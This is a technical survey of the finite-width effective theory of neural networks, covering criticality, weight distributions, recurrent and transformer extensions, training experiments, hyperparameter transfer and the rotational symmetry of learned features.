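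The formula for the shift fails near C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, the point that Roberts and Yaida recommend for tanh, because it assumes that the signal settles to a steady size within far fewer than n layers. With zero bias, the shift is of order 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the typical distance stays constant when C_W is about 1.31 at width 64 and about 1.13 at width 256. The paper has a single author, who used a language model to write the code and check derivations, so an independent replication would be useful. The code is public.

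Caesar also sent 128 pairs of inputs through random tanh networks and estimated how much information the outputs retained about each pair's similarity. For small signals, the estimate depended on width n and depth L only through n/L and fitted ½ log₂(1 + 1.2 n/L). This formula gives about 2.2 bits per pair for a network 16 times as wide as it is deep, and 0.6 bits when width and depth are equal.

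### Orthogonal weights

The ratio L/n matters partly because the weights are independent Gaussians. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so if the weight matrices are random orthogonal matrices instead, only the activation function contributes to the fluctuations in signal size.

In *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023) prove that preactivation fluctuations in tanh networks with orthogonal weights do not depend on depth at leading order in 1/n. With Gaussian weights, the fluctuations grow linearly with depth.

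A rough calculation at the critical point shows why fluctuations grow more with depth for Gaussian weights than for orthogonal ones. With Gaussian weights, each tanh layer of width n adds a relative variance of about 2/n to the squared signal, mostly from the random matrix. With orthogonal weights, only the curvature of tanh adds variance. The signal variance falls as 1/(2ℓ) with depth ℓ, so deep layers are almost linear, and layer ℓ adds only about 2.7/(nℓ²). The total therefore stays finite however many layers there are.

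L/n controls the fluctuations of plain perceptrons with Gaussian weights, but it is not a universal control parameter, because drawing the weights of the same architecture from a different distribution can remove the growth with depth. Whether it does also depends on the activation function. A ReLU switches off a random half of the neurons in every layer, so it changes the signal's length even when the weight matrix is a pure rotation. With orthogonal weights, each ReLU layer still adds a relative variance of 3/n, compared with 5/n for Gaussian weights, so the total still grows in proportion to L/n.

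The tanh result also depends on where the network sits on the edge of chaos. With C_b = 0.05, the signal settles at a nonzero size and the layers never become linear. Caesar predicts a drift of −0.51/n per layer here with orthogonal weights, so distances still shrink at a rate proportional to 1/n, though more slowly than with Gaussian weights. In the simulations, the edge shifted about a quarter as far as it did with Gaussian weights. Measured drifts and shifts were 13 to 18% below the predictions for orthogonal weights, and Caesar has not found the reason.

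Day and colleagues speculate that orthogonal weights remove noise from finite-width networks while keeping their useful feature learning. This needs separate evidence, because feature learning depends on the dNTK and related quantities, whose behaviour does not follow from the preactivation result.

### Recurrent networks fail sooner

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same weight matrix at every step. Unrolled in time, it looks like a deep network whose layers share their weights. At infinite width, the signal behaves as if each step had its own independently drawn matrix.

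Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, shows how quickly this stops being true. The simplest case has no activation function. The state after t steps is W^t x, where W is an n × n matrix of complex Gaussian entries with variance 1/n. Infinite-width theory predicts that the average squared signal stays at 1. The exact value is

Q = n/((t+1)(t+2)) · [Π(1 + j/n) − Π(1 − j/n)],

where both products run over j from 0 to t+1. This gives exactly 1 after one step, 1 + 1/n² after two and 1 + 5/n² after three. For longer sequences the leading correction is (t²/n)²/24, so the small parameter is t²/n instead of t/n. When t is comparable to √n, Q approaches (2/c²) sinh(c²/2) with c = t/√n.

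At a width of 10,000, this limiting formula gives 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 10 after 300 and 186 after 400. In a feedforward linear network with independent weights, the average would still be exactly 1. The results differ because a few directions that W happens to stretch slightly are stretched again at every step, whereas independent matrices stretch different directions each time.

If the network also receives a new input at each step, as the linear recurrent units in some modern sequence models do, the inputs' contributions add up. After 400 steps at the same width, the total is about 15 times the infinite-width prediction.

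Seleznova checked the formulas with 100,000 random draws, and the curves for different widths matched the predicted one. Real Gaussian weights gave larger signals than complex ones, which agrees with a proof that they must be at least as large. Signals grew faster still in ReLU and leaky ReLU recurrences but stayed near 1 in feedforward networks with the same activation functions. There is no theory yet for the nonlinear recurrences.

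These are again averages over draws, so a typical recurrent network may grow less than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes Gaussian weights, while modern recurrent models commonly use initializations designed for long sequences. Even so, a width of 10,000, which is very large for a 100-layer perceptron, is too small for a Gaussian linear recurrence that processes a few hundred words.

### Transformers and the ratio for a real model

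Most language models are transformers. Each transformer block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a small perceptron, with residual connections around each. Emily Dinan, Sho Yaida and Susan Zhang extended the effective theory to this architecture in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023). They followed signals forward and gradients backward through the blocks to derive how the initialization and the learning rates should scale with width, then trained vision and language models with the suggested scalings. These runs test whether the scalings are useful, not whether the predicted distributions are accurate.

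Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published its full configuration and it has no unusual components. It has 126 blocks, and the vector that passes from block to block has 16,384 components. Taking these as L and n gives

L/n = 126/16,384 ≈ 0.0077.

For a plain ReLU perceptron at criticality, the squared signal has a relative variance of about 5L/n, or 0.038. The squared signal would vary by about 20% between random draws, and a first-order expansion should work well.

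But Roberts and Yaida derived these formulas for perceptrons, and it is unclear which numbers to use for a transformer. Each block has an attention layer and a perceptron, so one could equally well count 252 layers and get 0.015. The choice of width matters much more. The infinite-width limit of an attention layer requires the number of attention heads to go to infinity, and this model has 128. Setting n to 128 gives a ratio of 0.98, which is not small.

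Residual connections can reduce the fluctuations in signal size. In the residual ReLU network with C_W = c/L, each layer adds a random vector whose variance is only c/(2L) of the signal's. The chance overlap between this vector and the existing signal gives the squared signal a relative variance of about 2c/(Ln). Over L layers this adds up to about 2c/n, so the fluctuations in signal size depend on 1/n rather than L/n. Transformers also rescale the signal before each attention layer and perceptron, which removes much of the remaining variation in size.

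The value 0.0077 is best read as a sign that the model is wide compared with its depth. It does not measure how far the model departs from infinite width, let alone how much its features changed during training.

### What an untrained network cannot test

The simulations described here do not test the dNTK and the ddNTKs, which govern how the NTK changes in training and are the part of the theory that matters most for features. Guillen and colleagues derive recursions for these quantities but do not check them numerically, since their comparisons cover only preactivations and the NTK. The dNTK and ddNTKs could also be simulated in untrained networks, though this would take more computation.

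Agreement with a simulation also cannot show that practitioners' networks satisfy the theory's assumptions, because the simulations use the same random draw from which the formulas are derived. A mismatch would expose an algebra mistake or show that the first-order term is not enough. PyTorch, for example, draws weights from a uniform distribution by default. According to Caesar, this changes the drift of nonlinear networks by an amount of order 1/n, the same order as the correction under test. The paper does not calculate the amount for tanh.

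Training breaks the assumption that the weights are independent of one another and of the data, starting with the first gradient step. Simulations at initialization cannot show how long the expansion stays accurate during training, or how that depends on the number of training examples and the learning rate.

These simulations use no labels. The same ensemble of untrained networks could be trained to tell cats from trucks, or daytime photographs from night-time ones. Before training, all of the ensemble's statistics are the same for both tasks, although the trained networks would need to represent different properties of the photographs.

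## Tests on networks during training

Most experiments on networks during training test the infinite-width theory or predictions about how learning rates scale with model size, and few bear on the finite-width corrections that Roberts and Yaida calculated.

### How deep a network can be and still train

In the infinite-width theory, correlations between inputs settle over about ξ layers, where ξ = 1/|ln χ⊥| in the ordered phase. This depth scale should limit how deep a network can be and still train. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) tested this on fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. C_b was fixed at 0.05 and C_W varied from 1 to 4. The networks fitted their training data only when the depth was below about 6ξ, which is about 117 layers at χ⊥ = 0.95.

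The boundary was in the same place for both datasets, for short and long training runs, and for two training algorithms, as expected if it depended only on the random initialization. Schoenholz and colleagues took the factor of 6 from their measurements and had no derivation for it. They measured training accuracy, so the result concerns whether a network can be trained, not how well it handles new examples.

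*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines "signal propagation" and uses the phrase to mean only that correlations between inputs stay roughly the same from layer to layer. The criticism of the wording is fair, because a network can push all correlations close to 1 and still keep small differences between inputs. But ξ is well defined, and the limit of 6ξ is testable whatever the wording.

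Dropout, which sets a random fraction of the activations to zero during training, allows a sharper test. The random choice is made afresh for each input, so two copies of the same photograph no longer produce identical signals, and ξ stays finite for every choice of C_W and C_b. The typical size of the gradients can still be stable, because dropout only raises the effective weight variance for a single input. If only gradient size mattered, very deep networks near the critical point would still train. Schoenholz and colleagues dropped 1%, 2% and 6% of the activations and found that even 1% limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. The maximum trainable depth again followed ξ, so lost correlations explain the limit better than gradient size does.

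### Ten thousand layers, and the choice of a critical point

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, found the same limit of about 6ξ in convolutional networks with tanh neurons. They also trained networks of up to 10,000 layers without normalization or residual connections. These networks reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and depth did not affect how many passes through the data they needed.

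Very deep networks needed more than criticality to train well. At 4,000 layers, a critical network with Gaussian weights stayed below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps, while one with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000. Gaussian matrices stretch some directions much more than others, and the imbalance compounds with depth. Convolution adds another problem, because each layer mixes neighbouring positions in the image, which gradually blurs the spatial pattern. Xiao and colleagues avoided the blurring by starting with nonzero weights only at the centre of each filter.

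The 10,000-layer networks had 128 channels, so their depth-to-width ratio L/n was about 78. Roberts and Yaida's expansion cannot describe a network with Gaussian weights at that ratio. The 10,000-layer networks trained well, which fits Day and colleagues' result that fluctuations in tanh networks with orthogonal weights do not grow with depth at leading order.

Caesar tested the finite-width shift of the edge of chaos by training tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data, without normalization or residual connections. The table gives the average test accuracy of 100 networks for each setting.

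| Initialization | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default, C_W = 1/3 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian, C_W = 1, C_b = 0 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Gaussian, point further along the infinite-width edge | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| The same with the finite-width correction | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| Orthogonal, C_W = 1, C_b = 0 | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Orthogonal, point further along the infinite-width edge | 95.8% | 95.5% |

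The default setting never did better than always guessing the most common digit. The second row uses the critical point that Roberts and Yaida recommend for tanh. It works at 32 layers but does much worse at 96, where L/n is 1.5 and their theory no longer applies. Moving along the edge to a point with a larger signal helped a great deal, but part of the gain came from the different first-layer variance used in those runs.

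The finite-width correction made no measurable difference to accuracy. At 96 layers, accuracy with and without it differed by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. At 32 layers, the correction shortened training slightly, from 164 steps to 159. There is good evidence that the edge shifts in random networks, but these experiments do not show that the shift affects the accuracy of trained ones.

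### How dropout shortens the depth scale

Schoenholz and colleagues showed that dropout makes ξ finite. In *Dropout Universality*, Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) calculates how fast ξ shrinks as dropout increases and finds that the rate depends on whether the activation function has a kink.

Let h be the amount by which one layer lowers the correlation between two identical inputs, starting from 1. For a ReLU network without biases, h is simply the fraction of activations dropped. Let m be 1 minus the correlation at which the two inputs settle after many layers. On the edge of chaos, dropout pushes the inputs apart and the curvature of the activation function pulls them back together. For smooth functions, the two effects balance when

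h = (g/2) m²,

where g measures the curvature. The depth scale is then ξ ≈ 1/√(2gh).

For ReLU the balance is h = κ m^(3/2), with κ = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.30. When two signals are nearly equal, they lie on opposite sides of zero in a fraction of neurons proportional to √m. In those neurons the squared difference between the outputs is proportional to m, so multiplying the two gives the power 3/2. The depth scale ξ then falls as h^(−1/3). Ten times as much dropout shortens it by a factor of about 3.2 for smooth activation functions and 2.2 for ReLU. This classification depends only on smoothness, so it groups tanh with GELU, which Roberts and Yaida separate.

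For a ReLU network without biases that drops 10% of its activations, the full correlation map gives ξ ≈ 2.3 layers. By the 6ξ rule, such a network should train up to a depth of about 14 layers.

The formula for smooth functions suggests that dropout should vary with depth. The overall decay rate depends on the average of √h over layers, which, for a fixed total amount of dropout, is largest when every layer has the same share, so uneven dropout slows the decay. Dropping 20% of activations in half the layers instead of 10% everywhere lengthens the effective ξ by a factor of √2. The result is the same whichever half is used, but Fernandez Sarmiento chooses the layers nearest the input because noise added early passes through more of the network and so regularizes more of it.

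The experiments mostly test this separate argument. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Fernandez Sarmiento found that moving a block of three dropout layers from the input end to the output end raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 39.5%. The propagation theory assigns the same ξ to every position of the block, so it cannot explain the difference.

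Early dropout lowered the final test loss of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 by 18 to 35% compared with uniform dropout. The reduction was only 1.4 to 2.5% when each run was measured at its best point in training, so most of the benefit came from slower overfitting late in training. Fernandez Sarmiento also used the CIFAR test data to choose the dropout profiles, which may make them look better than they are. On a speech dataset, where the profiles were chosen using separate validation data, early dropout still lowered the test loss by 12.6%. On two versions of a larger image task, the reduction was only about 1 to 2%.

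### Normalization and residual connections

The depth limits above apply to plain networks, in which each layer multiplies the signal by a factor and these factors compound with depth. Most modern architectures are designed to avoid this compounding.

Normalization rescales the signal, usually before or after each layer. If a ReLU network has no biases and normalization rescales every layer's preactivations to a fixed size, C_W has no effect on the signals at initialization, because any change in the weights' scale cancels out. The parallel condition χ∥ = 1 then no longer constrains anything. But this rescaling doesn't change the angle between two inputs' signals, so different inputs still become more alike with depth.

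Batch normalization also subtracts an average over a group of training examples, but Greg Yang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that it makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in networks without residual connections, whatever the initial weight variance. Roberts and Yaida's critical points therefore do not apply to such networks.

Residual connections make a network much less sensitive to errors in the initialization. In a residual ReLU network with C_W = c/L, choosing c = 2.1 instead of 2 raises the signal variance by only about 5% at any depth. Easy training of such a network over a wide range of C_W is not evidence for or against the classification of activation functions.

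Xiao and colleagues found that the test accuracy of their plain networks stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. They concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably do more than make training possible, and also help define a better class of models. If so, a theory of trainability explains only part of why practitioners use them.

### Finite networks against their kernel limits

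At infinite width, with NTK scaling and a small learning rate, a trained network should make the same predictions as kernel regression. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared finite networks with kernel regression on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had 3 layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional networks had 8 layers with 512 channels. All had ReLU neurons near criticality and were trained with squared error.

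The infinite-width kernels were more accurate than the finite fully connected networks and the finite convolutional networks that passed every image position separately to the output layer. But finite convolutional networks that averaged each channel over the whole image were more accurate than their kernels.

Lee and colleagues then averaged the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, which is called ensembling. Ensembles of fully connected networks matched the kernel, so the single networks did worse mainly because their predictions varied between starts. The finite-width theory predicts this kind of deviation at L/n = 0.0015, though Lee and colleagues did not compare its size with any formula. Ensembles of the convolutional networks with averaging did much better than the best kernels, so random variation does not explain that difference.

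*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the advantage of convolutional networks to finite width, because a fixed kernel cannot fully describe how they train. Finite width allows the kernel to change, but other factors can change it too. Lee and colleagues found that large learning rates and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, stop networks from matching the kernel even at large widths. Both usually improved accuracy, typically by 1 or 2 percentage points. In convolutional networks without averaging, weight decay combined with early stopping added 10 to 15 points and made them more accurate than their kernels.

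Stanislav Fort and colleagues reported in 2020 that the empirical NTK changes fastest in the first few passes through the data. In 2022 Nikhil Vyas, Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran found that it keeps changing for most of training, and that in realistic settings networks improve faster with more data than kernels do. Both findings count against the fixed-kernel limit as a model of ordinary training, but they do not test the dNTK formulas, because the changes are too large for a first-order correction.

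Networks whose hidden layers change more also do not always predict better. On CIFAR-10, the infinite-width kernel beat single fully connected networks even when Lee and colleagues tuned the networks with large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping.

### The same network at different widths

Under maximal update scaling, the infinite-width limit includes feature learning, so wide networks should resemble one another even though their hidden layers change. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this on image classifiers and language models in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They mainly trained the networks on a stream of data with few or no repeated examples, as developers of large language models do.

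The width needed for agreement grew with the difficulty of the task. On CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, residual networks with 128 channels had nearly the same loss curves as much wider ones over a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks needed about 512 channels to agree over four passes. Transformers trained on text from Wikipedia needed widths of around 4,000. All of these widths are in the range practitioners use.

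At all sufficiently large widths, the networks had similar average losses during training, and their outputs for the correct answer on a single test image or hidden word also followed nearly the same path. Hidden-layer kernels and the transformers' attention matrices, which set how strongly each position draws on the others, also converged as the networks got wider.

The preactivations show where the 2021 theory stops applying. Before training, their distribution over the neurons of a layer was close to Gaussian at every width. After training on CIFAR-5m, the distribution in the last block of the residual networks was clearly non-Gaussian and had almost the same shape at different widths. Roberts and Yaida's four-point vertex measures a departure from a Gaussian that shrinks as 1/n, but the departure after training did not shrink with width. In the transformers, the trained distributions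 were still quite Gaussian, though their means and variances had changed.

Networks of different widths diverged more as training continued, and did so earlier on harder tasks. Part of this deviation came from random initialization. The variance of the output across initializations fell in inverse proportion to width, as finite-width theory predicts, and ensembling removed it. A larger part of the deviation remained after ensembling. On the harder tasks, an ensemble of narrow networks did worse than a single wide network, a gap Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width.

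In small three-layer networks that learned a quadratic function in the lazy regime, the bias came from the eigenfunctions of the average NTK, which differed with width. The eigenvalues, which set how fast a network learns each eigenfunction, were nearly the same at all widths. In narrow networks, more of the target function lay along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, so learning was slower. The kernels of the residual networks after training on CIFAR-5m showed a similar pattern. Width therefore affects features in the theory's sense, as kernel eigenfunctions, but these measurements do not show what any eigenfunction represents in an image.

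Vyas and colleagues also tested how the loss depends on width late in training by fitting

loss = C n^(−β) + D,

where D is the loss at infinite width. An expansion in 1/n around the feature-learning limit predicts β = 1 for every task. On ImageNet and the Wikipedia text, the fitted exponents differed from each other and were well away from 1. The fit has three free parameters, and no one has measured D directly, so the exact exponents are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a first-order correction does not describe these networks once they have trained for a long time.

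Training on repeated data weakened the agreement further. When the group trained many times on the same 200,000 images, the training loss did not converge across widths, even for the widest networks, although the test loss did. When half of the labels were wrong, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

These experiments hold training time fixed as width grows. Large models usually train on more data as well, so their deviations from infinite width need not shrink with size. Vyas and colleagues suggest that theorists could use the infinite-width limit to study phenomena such as learning from examples in a prompt. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiments did not measure those phenomena.

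### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

If the loss curves of small and large networks agree when settings are scaled correctly, the best learning rate for a small network should also work for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues tested this in 2021. They tuned the settings of a language model with 40 million parameters, then used them with maximal update scaling to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used about 7% as much compute as the large training run.

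Hyperparameter transfer can work even when the networks' losses differ. To explain this, *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* conjectures that one part of the loss reduction hardly depends on width and determines the best settings, while another part improves with width but barely affects those settings. It also includes artificial problems in which transfer is no better than tuning the large model directly, so correct width exponents do not guarantee useful transfer.

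Depth needs its own scaling rule. Consider a residual network with L blocks, where each block's output is multiplied by L^(−α) before being added to the signal. At initialization the blocks' contributions have random directions, so their sum is about √L times one contribution, and with α = 1/2 the signal stays of order one at any depth. During training, however, the changes in different blocks move the network's output in the same direction, so their sum is about L times one change. For the network's output to change by order one, each block's output before scaling must change by about L^(α−1). With α = 1/2 this change is about 0.1 for 100 blocks and goes to zero as depth increases. With α = 1 it is of order one at every depth.

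Nolan Dey and colleagues, including Boris Hanin, developed this second choice into a full set of scaling rules for transformers, called CompleteP, in *Don't be lazy* (2025). They argue that with α = 1/2, each block eventually behaves like its own linear approximation, so the network makes poor use of its depth. With CompleteP, learning rates tuned on shallow models transferred to deeper ones, and the group reported using 12 to 34% less computation than with the previous best rules. Training was also efficient for more combinations of width and depth.

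These results are strong evidence for the scaling arguments about how quantities grow with n and L. They do not test the coefficients of the finite-width expansion, because transfer requires only the right exponents. CompleteP also keeps each block's update large, whereas in the 2021 theory, changes in the hidden layers are small corrections.

### Does training lead to the edge of chaos?

In Roberts and Yaida's theory, criticality is a property of the randomly initialized network. Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, claim that training moves networks towards an edge of chaos, where they perform best. They define this edge differently. They design an image classifier with a late hidden layer that has as many neurons as the input has components, and repeatedly feed that layer's output back in as input. The network is ordered if the outputs for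 two nearly identical images converge, and chaotic if they stay apart.

In a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network, the test loss was lowest at about the time they crossed from order to chaos during training. Both then continued into chaos and began to overfit. A residual network and a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, started in the chaotic phase and moved towards the edge of chaos as their accuracy rose. A very deep DenseNet stayed chaotic until Feng and colleagues added weight decay and dropout.

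This definition has no obvious relevance to classification, because a classifier applies its layers to an image only once. Feng and colleagues argue that a network at the edge has the largest number of distinct long-run states and therefore probably transmits the most information in a single pass. That inference is plausible for some systems, but they demonstrated it only for a simple one-variable equation.

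*Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies a case in which the two definitions can be compared. The network had one hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons and classified small pictures of clothing. For this kind of layer, the boundary depends only on the mean and variance of the weights. The mean stayed close to zero, so the boundary was at a weight variance of 1/n. This corresponds to C_W = 1 with no biases, the critical point Roberts and Yaida find for tanh.

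The group started the network at C_W = 0.25. The weight variance grew steadily, and the test loss was lowest when C_W was around 1. Changing the learning rate, momentum or number of examples per step changed how quickly this happened, but the test loss was still lowest near C_W = 1. This is weaker support than it seems because, in the ordered phase, the weight variance and the amount of training rise together in all these runs. Any network that overfits after a certain amount of training would show the same pattern. Starting from several different weight variances would separate the two explanations.

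Weight decay is a better test, since it changes where the variance ends up. The network did best with a decay strength of 0.00009, which left it almost exactly at the boundary. This result comes from one small network on one dataset. The measure is also limited because the formula uses only the mean and variance of the weights, and randomly shuffling the trained weights would destroy everything the network had learned without changing either.

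Fernandez Sarmiento's measurements also show how far training can move a network from the random-weight prediction. In a 12-layer ReLU network with 0.1% dropout, the average correlation between different CIFAR-10 images at the last layer was 0.90 before training, approaching a predicted limit of 0.98. After 35 passes through the data, it had fallen to 0.76. Training had made the network's representations of different images less similar, which the theory of random weights cannot predict.

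The evidence therefore supports starting a plain deep network near criticality, but it does not show that training generally makes networks critical in the same sense.

### The untested aspect ratio

Roberts and Yaida's optimal ratio of depth to width remains largely untested. A direct test would train plain critical networks of several widths, vary the depth of each, and check whether the depth that gives the best accuracy grows in proportion to width. For networks with ten outputs, that depth should also be about 7.5 times larger for tanh than for ReLU at the same width.

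None of these experiments tested the formula for the optimal depth-to-width ratio. Caesar compared initializations, using networks with ratios between 0.5 and 3, all far above the predicted optimum of 0.12 for tanh. Dey and colleagues found a range of efficient shapes for transformers with residual connections and normalization, to which the formula does not apply.

The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who varied width at a fixed depth. For a three-layer ReLU network with ten outputs, the formula gives an optimal width of about 190. The accuracy of Lee and colleagues' fully connected networks rose steadily with width, and the infinite-width kernel outperformed a network of width 2,048. Neither result suggests an optimum near 190, although three layers are few for a formula derived for deep networks. One type of convolutional network did perform best at an intermediate width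 with NTK scaling, but not with the standard parametrization.

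## What statistics of random networks can say about features in principle

Even a perfect theory of random networks could not predict which direction in a layer's activation space a trained network will use to represent whiskers, because all directions are equally likely when the weights are drawn at random, at every width and depth.

### Rotating the neurons of a layer

Collect the preactivations of one layer into a vector z(x) with n components, one per neuron. The network equation then reads

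z(x) = b + W s(x),

where s(x) lists the activations of the layer before, b lists the biases and W is the matrix of weights. Multiplying both sides by an orthogonal matrix O, a length-preserving rotation or reflection, gives

O z(x) = O b + (O W) s(x).

The joint density of a vector of independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variance depends only on the sum of their squares, which O leaves unchanged. So O b has the same distribution as b. Each column of W is also such a vector, so O W has the same distribution as W. Since b and W are independent of each other and of s(x), the rotated preactivations O z have the same distribution as z, for all inputs at once.

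The preactivations along any direction u, given by the weighted sum u·z(x), therefore have the same statistics as those of a single neuron. The four-point vertex V gives a numerical check. The connected four-point correlation of one neuron is 3V/n, and the covariance of two neurons' squares is V/n. For the diagonal direction (z₁ + z₂)/√2, the correlation is

¼ (3V + 3V + 6V)/n = 3V/n,

the same as for one neuron.

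This symmetry requires Gaussian or random orthogonal weights. In the second layer of a critical ReLU network with many inputs, Gaussian weights give a correlation of 15K²/n for both a single neuron and the diagonal. Uniform weights with the same variance give 7.8K²/n for a single neuron and 11.4K²/n for the diagonal, so directions that line up with neurons differ slightly from directions in between. The activation function similarly distinguishes these directions because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU activations are never negative. In both cases the neurons remain interchangeable, so the ensemble singles out no particular neuron.

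### How training picks a direction

Take a network with one hidden layer of linear neurons and output f = v·z, where v is the vector of output weights. One gradient step on the example x_a with label y changes the hidden preactivations, through the hidden weights, by

Δz(x) = −η (f − y)(x·x_a) v.

In any one network, training moves the representations of all inputs along the same line, parallel to v, and so breaks the symmetry. Across networks, v is equally likely to point in any direction, so the average of Δz is zero. Similarly, when many pieces of iron cool without an external field, each magnetizes along some axis, but their average magnetization is zero.

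For nonlinear neurons, the symmetry that remains after training is weaker. If we relabel the neurons of a hidden layer together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, and the relabelled initial weights were equally likely. Suppose every trained network of width 100 has exactly one neuron that outputs 1 for photographs with whiskers, and all other neurons output 0. Each neuron's average response to whiskers across networks is then 0.01. The full distribution shows that single neurons respond strongly, since one in a hundred outputs 1, but not which neuron to look at in a given network.

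Bayesian training leads to the same conclusion. *Deep kernel processes* (2020) proves it for deep Gaussian processes, which are stacks of random functions in which each layer's covariance depends only on inner products between the previous layer's outputs. Rotating the hidden features changes neither the prior nor the probability of the labels, so it does not change the posterior, which therefore favours no direction in the hidden layers after any amount of data.

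The optimizer affects what happens in a single run. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares optimizers that fit a matrix as a product of two factors. Rotating both factors together leaves the product unchanged. When the starting point was rotated, gradient descent gave the same fitted matrix to within a relative error of 10⁻¹⁵, but Adam's result changed by about a third of its size. Adam scales each parameter's step using that parameter's recent gradients, so its result depends on the choice of axes. But no set of axes can be best for Adam on average, because the Gaussian starting distribution has no preferred axes.

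The neuron axes are a privileged basis if the architecture or the training makes them special. Otherwise, a single neuron carries little information of its own, as *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out. A transformer's architecture does not privilege any basis of the residual stream, the vector that passes from block to block. *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the function exactly unchanged. This works because the usual normalization step divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not affect. If a model represents French text along one direction, a rotated copy with identical outputs represents it along another. A feature direction therefore has meaning only relative to the matrices that write it and read it.

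### Kernel eigenfunctions survive the average

Inner products between the representations of two inputs do not depend on the choice of axes. The kernel of a single network, defined as z(x)·z(x′)/n, stays the same when z is replaced by Oz for any orthogonal matrix O, because OᵀO is the identity. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) gives this proof for the Gram matrix, the table of such inner products for all pairs of inputs.

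Suppose training adds a signal √n h(x) u to the preactivations, where h(x) is large for photographs with whiskers and the unit vector u differs from network to network. The kernel gains the term h(x)h(x′) whatever u is, so averaging over networks removes the direction u but keeps the function h.

An eigenfunction φ of a kernel is a function that the kernel reproduces up to a factor λ, its eigenvalue:

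E_x′[K(x, x′) φ(x′)] = λ φ(x),

where the average runs over the data. For a finite set of inputs, the eigenfunctions are the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, with eigenvalues that differ only by a factor of the number of inputs. Take two photographs of cats and two of trucks, with kernel entries of 1 for a photograph with itself, 0.8 within each kind and 0.2 between kinds. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 2.2, has the same value on all four photographs. The next, with eigenvalue 1.4, is positive on the cats and negative on the trucks. The other two have eigenvalue 0.2, and each distinguishes the two photographs of one kind.

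This calculation used no labels. The second eigenvector separates cats from trucks only because we assumed that photographs of the same kind resemble each other in the kernel. If daytime photographs resembled each other more, the eigenvector would separate day from night. The kernel of a random multilayer perceptron does not depend on the shape of a whisker, because shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way leaves the kernel unchanged.

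Criticality matters here because the kernel's eigenvalues change with depth. Roberts and Yaida decompose the kernel of two nearby inputs in this way. For inputs of equal length, the eigenvector that distinguishes them has eigenvalue D/2, where D is the mean squared difference between their preactivations. In the ordered phase, this eigenvalue shrinks exponentially with depth.

An example with infinitely many inputs can be solved by hand. Let the inputs lie evenly on a circle, and take the second layer of an infinitely wide ReLU network at criticality, scaled so that K(x, x) = 1. The ReLU correlation formula from the section on infinite width then gives, for two inputs separated by an angle θ,

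K(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

Because K depends only on the angle, its eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues are its Fourier coefficients.

| Waves around the circle | Number of eigenfunctions | Eigenvalue of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0018 |

The symmetry of the data determines these eigenfunctions, so they are the same for every activation function and depth. The network affects only their ranking. By the earlier formula λ/(λ + T/P), Bayesian training with a noise-to-data ratio T/P of 0.01 learns 82% of a pattern with two waves and 15% of a pattern with four.

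Eigenfunctions are therefore candidates for features, but they have two weaknesses. The sine and the cosine with the same number of waves share an eigenvalue, so the kernel identifies them only as a pair. Correlated properties cause a worse problem. Suppose a representation contains exactly two equally strong features, one for whiskers and one for fur, which often occur together and have correlation ρ. The eigenfunctions are then mixtures of the two features, "whiskers plus fur" with eigenvalue 1 + ρ and "whiskers minus fur" with eigenvalue 1 − ρ.

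### Renormalization as a programme for interpretability

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, make the most developed case that ideas from renormalization can help interpretability. They explicitly do not claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory. They use "feature" for any component that captures meaningful structure in the data and the model, including activation directions and kernel eigenfunctions.

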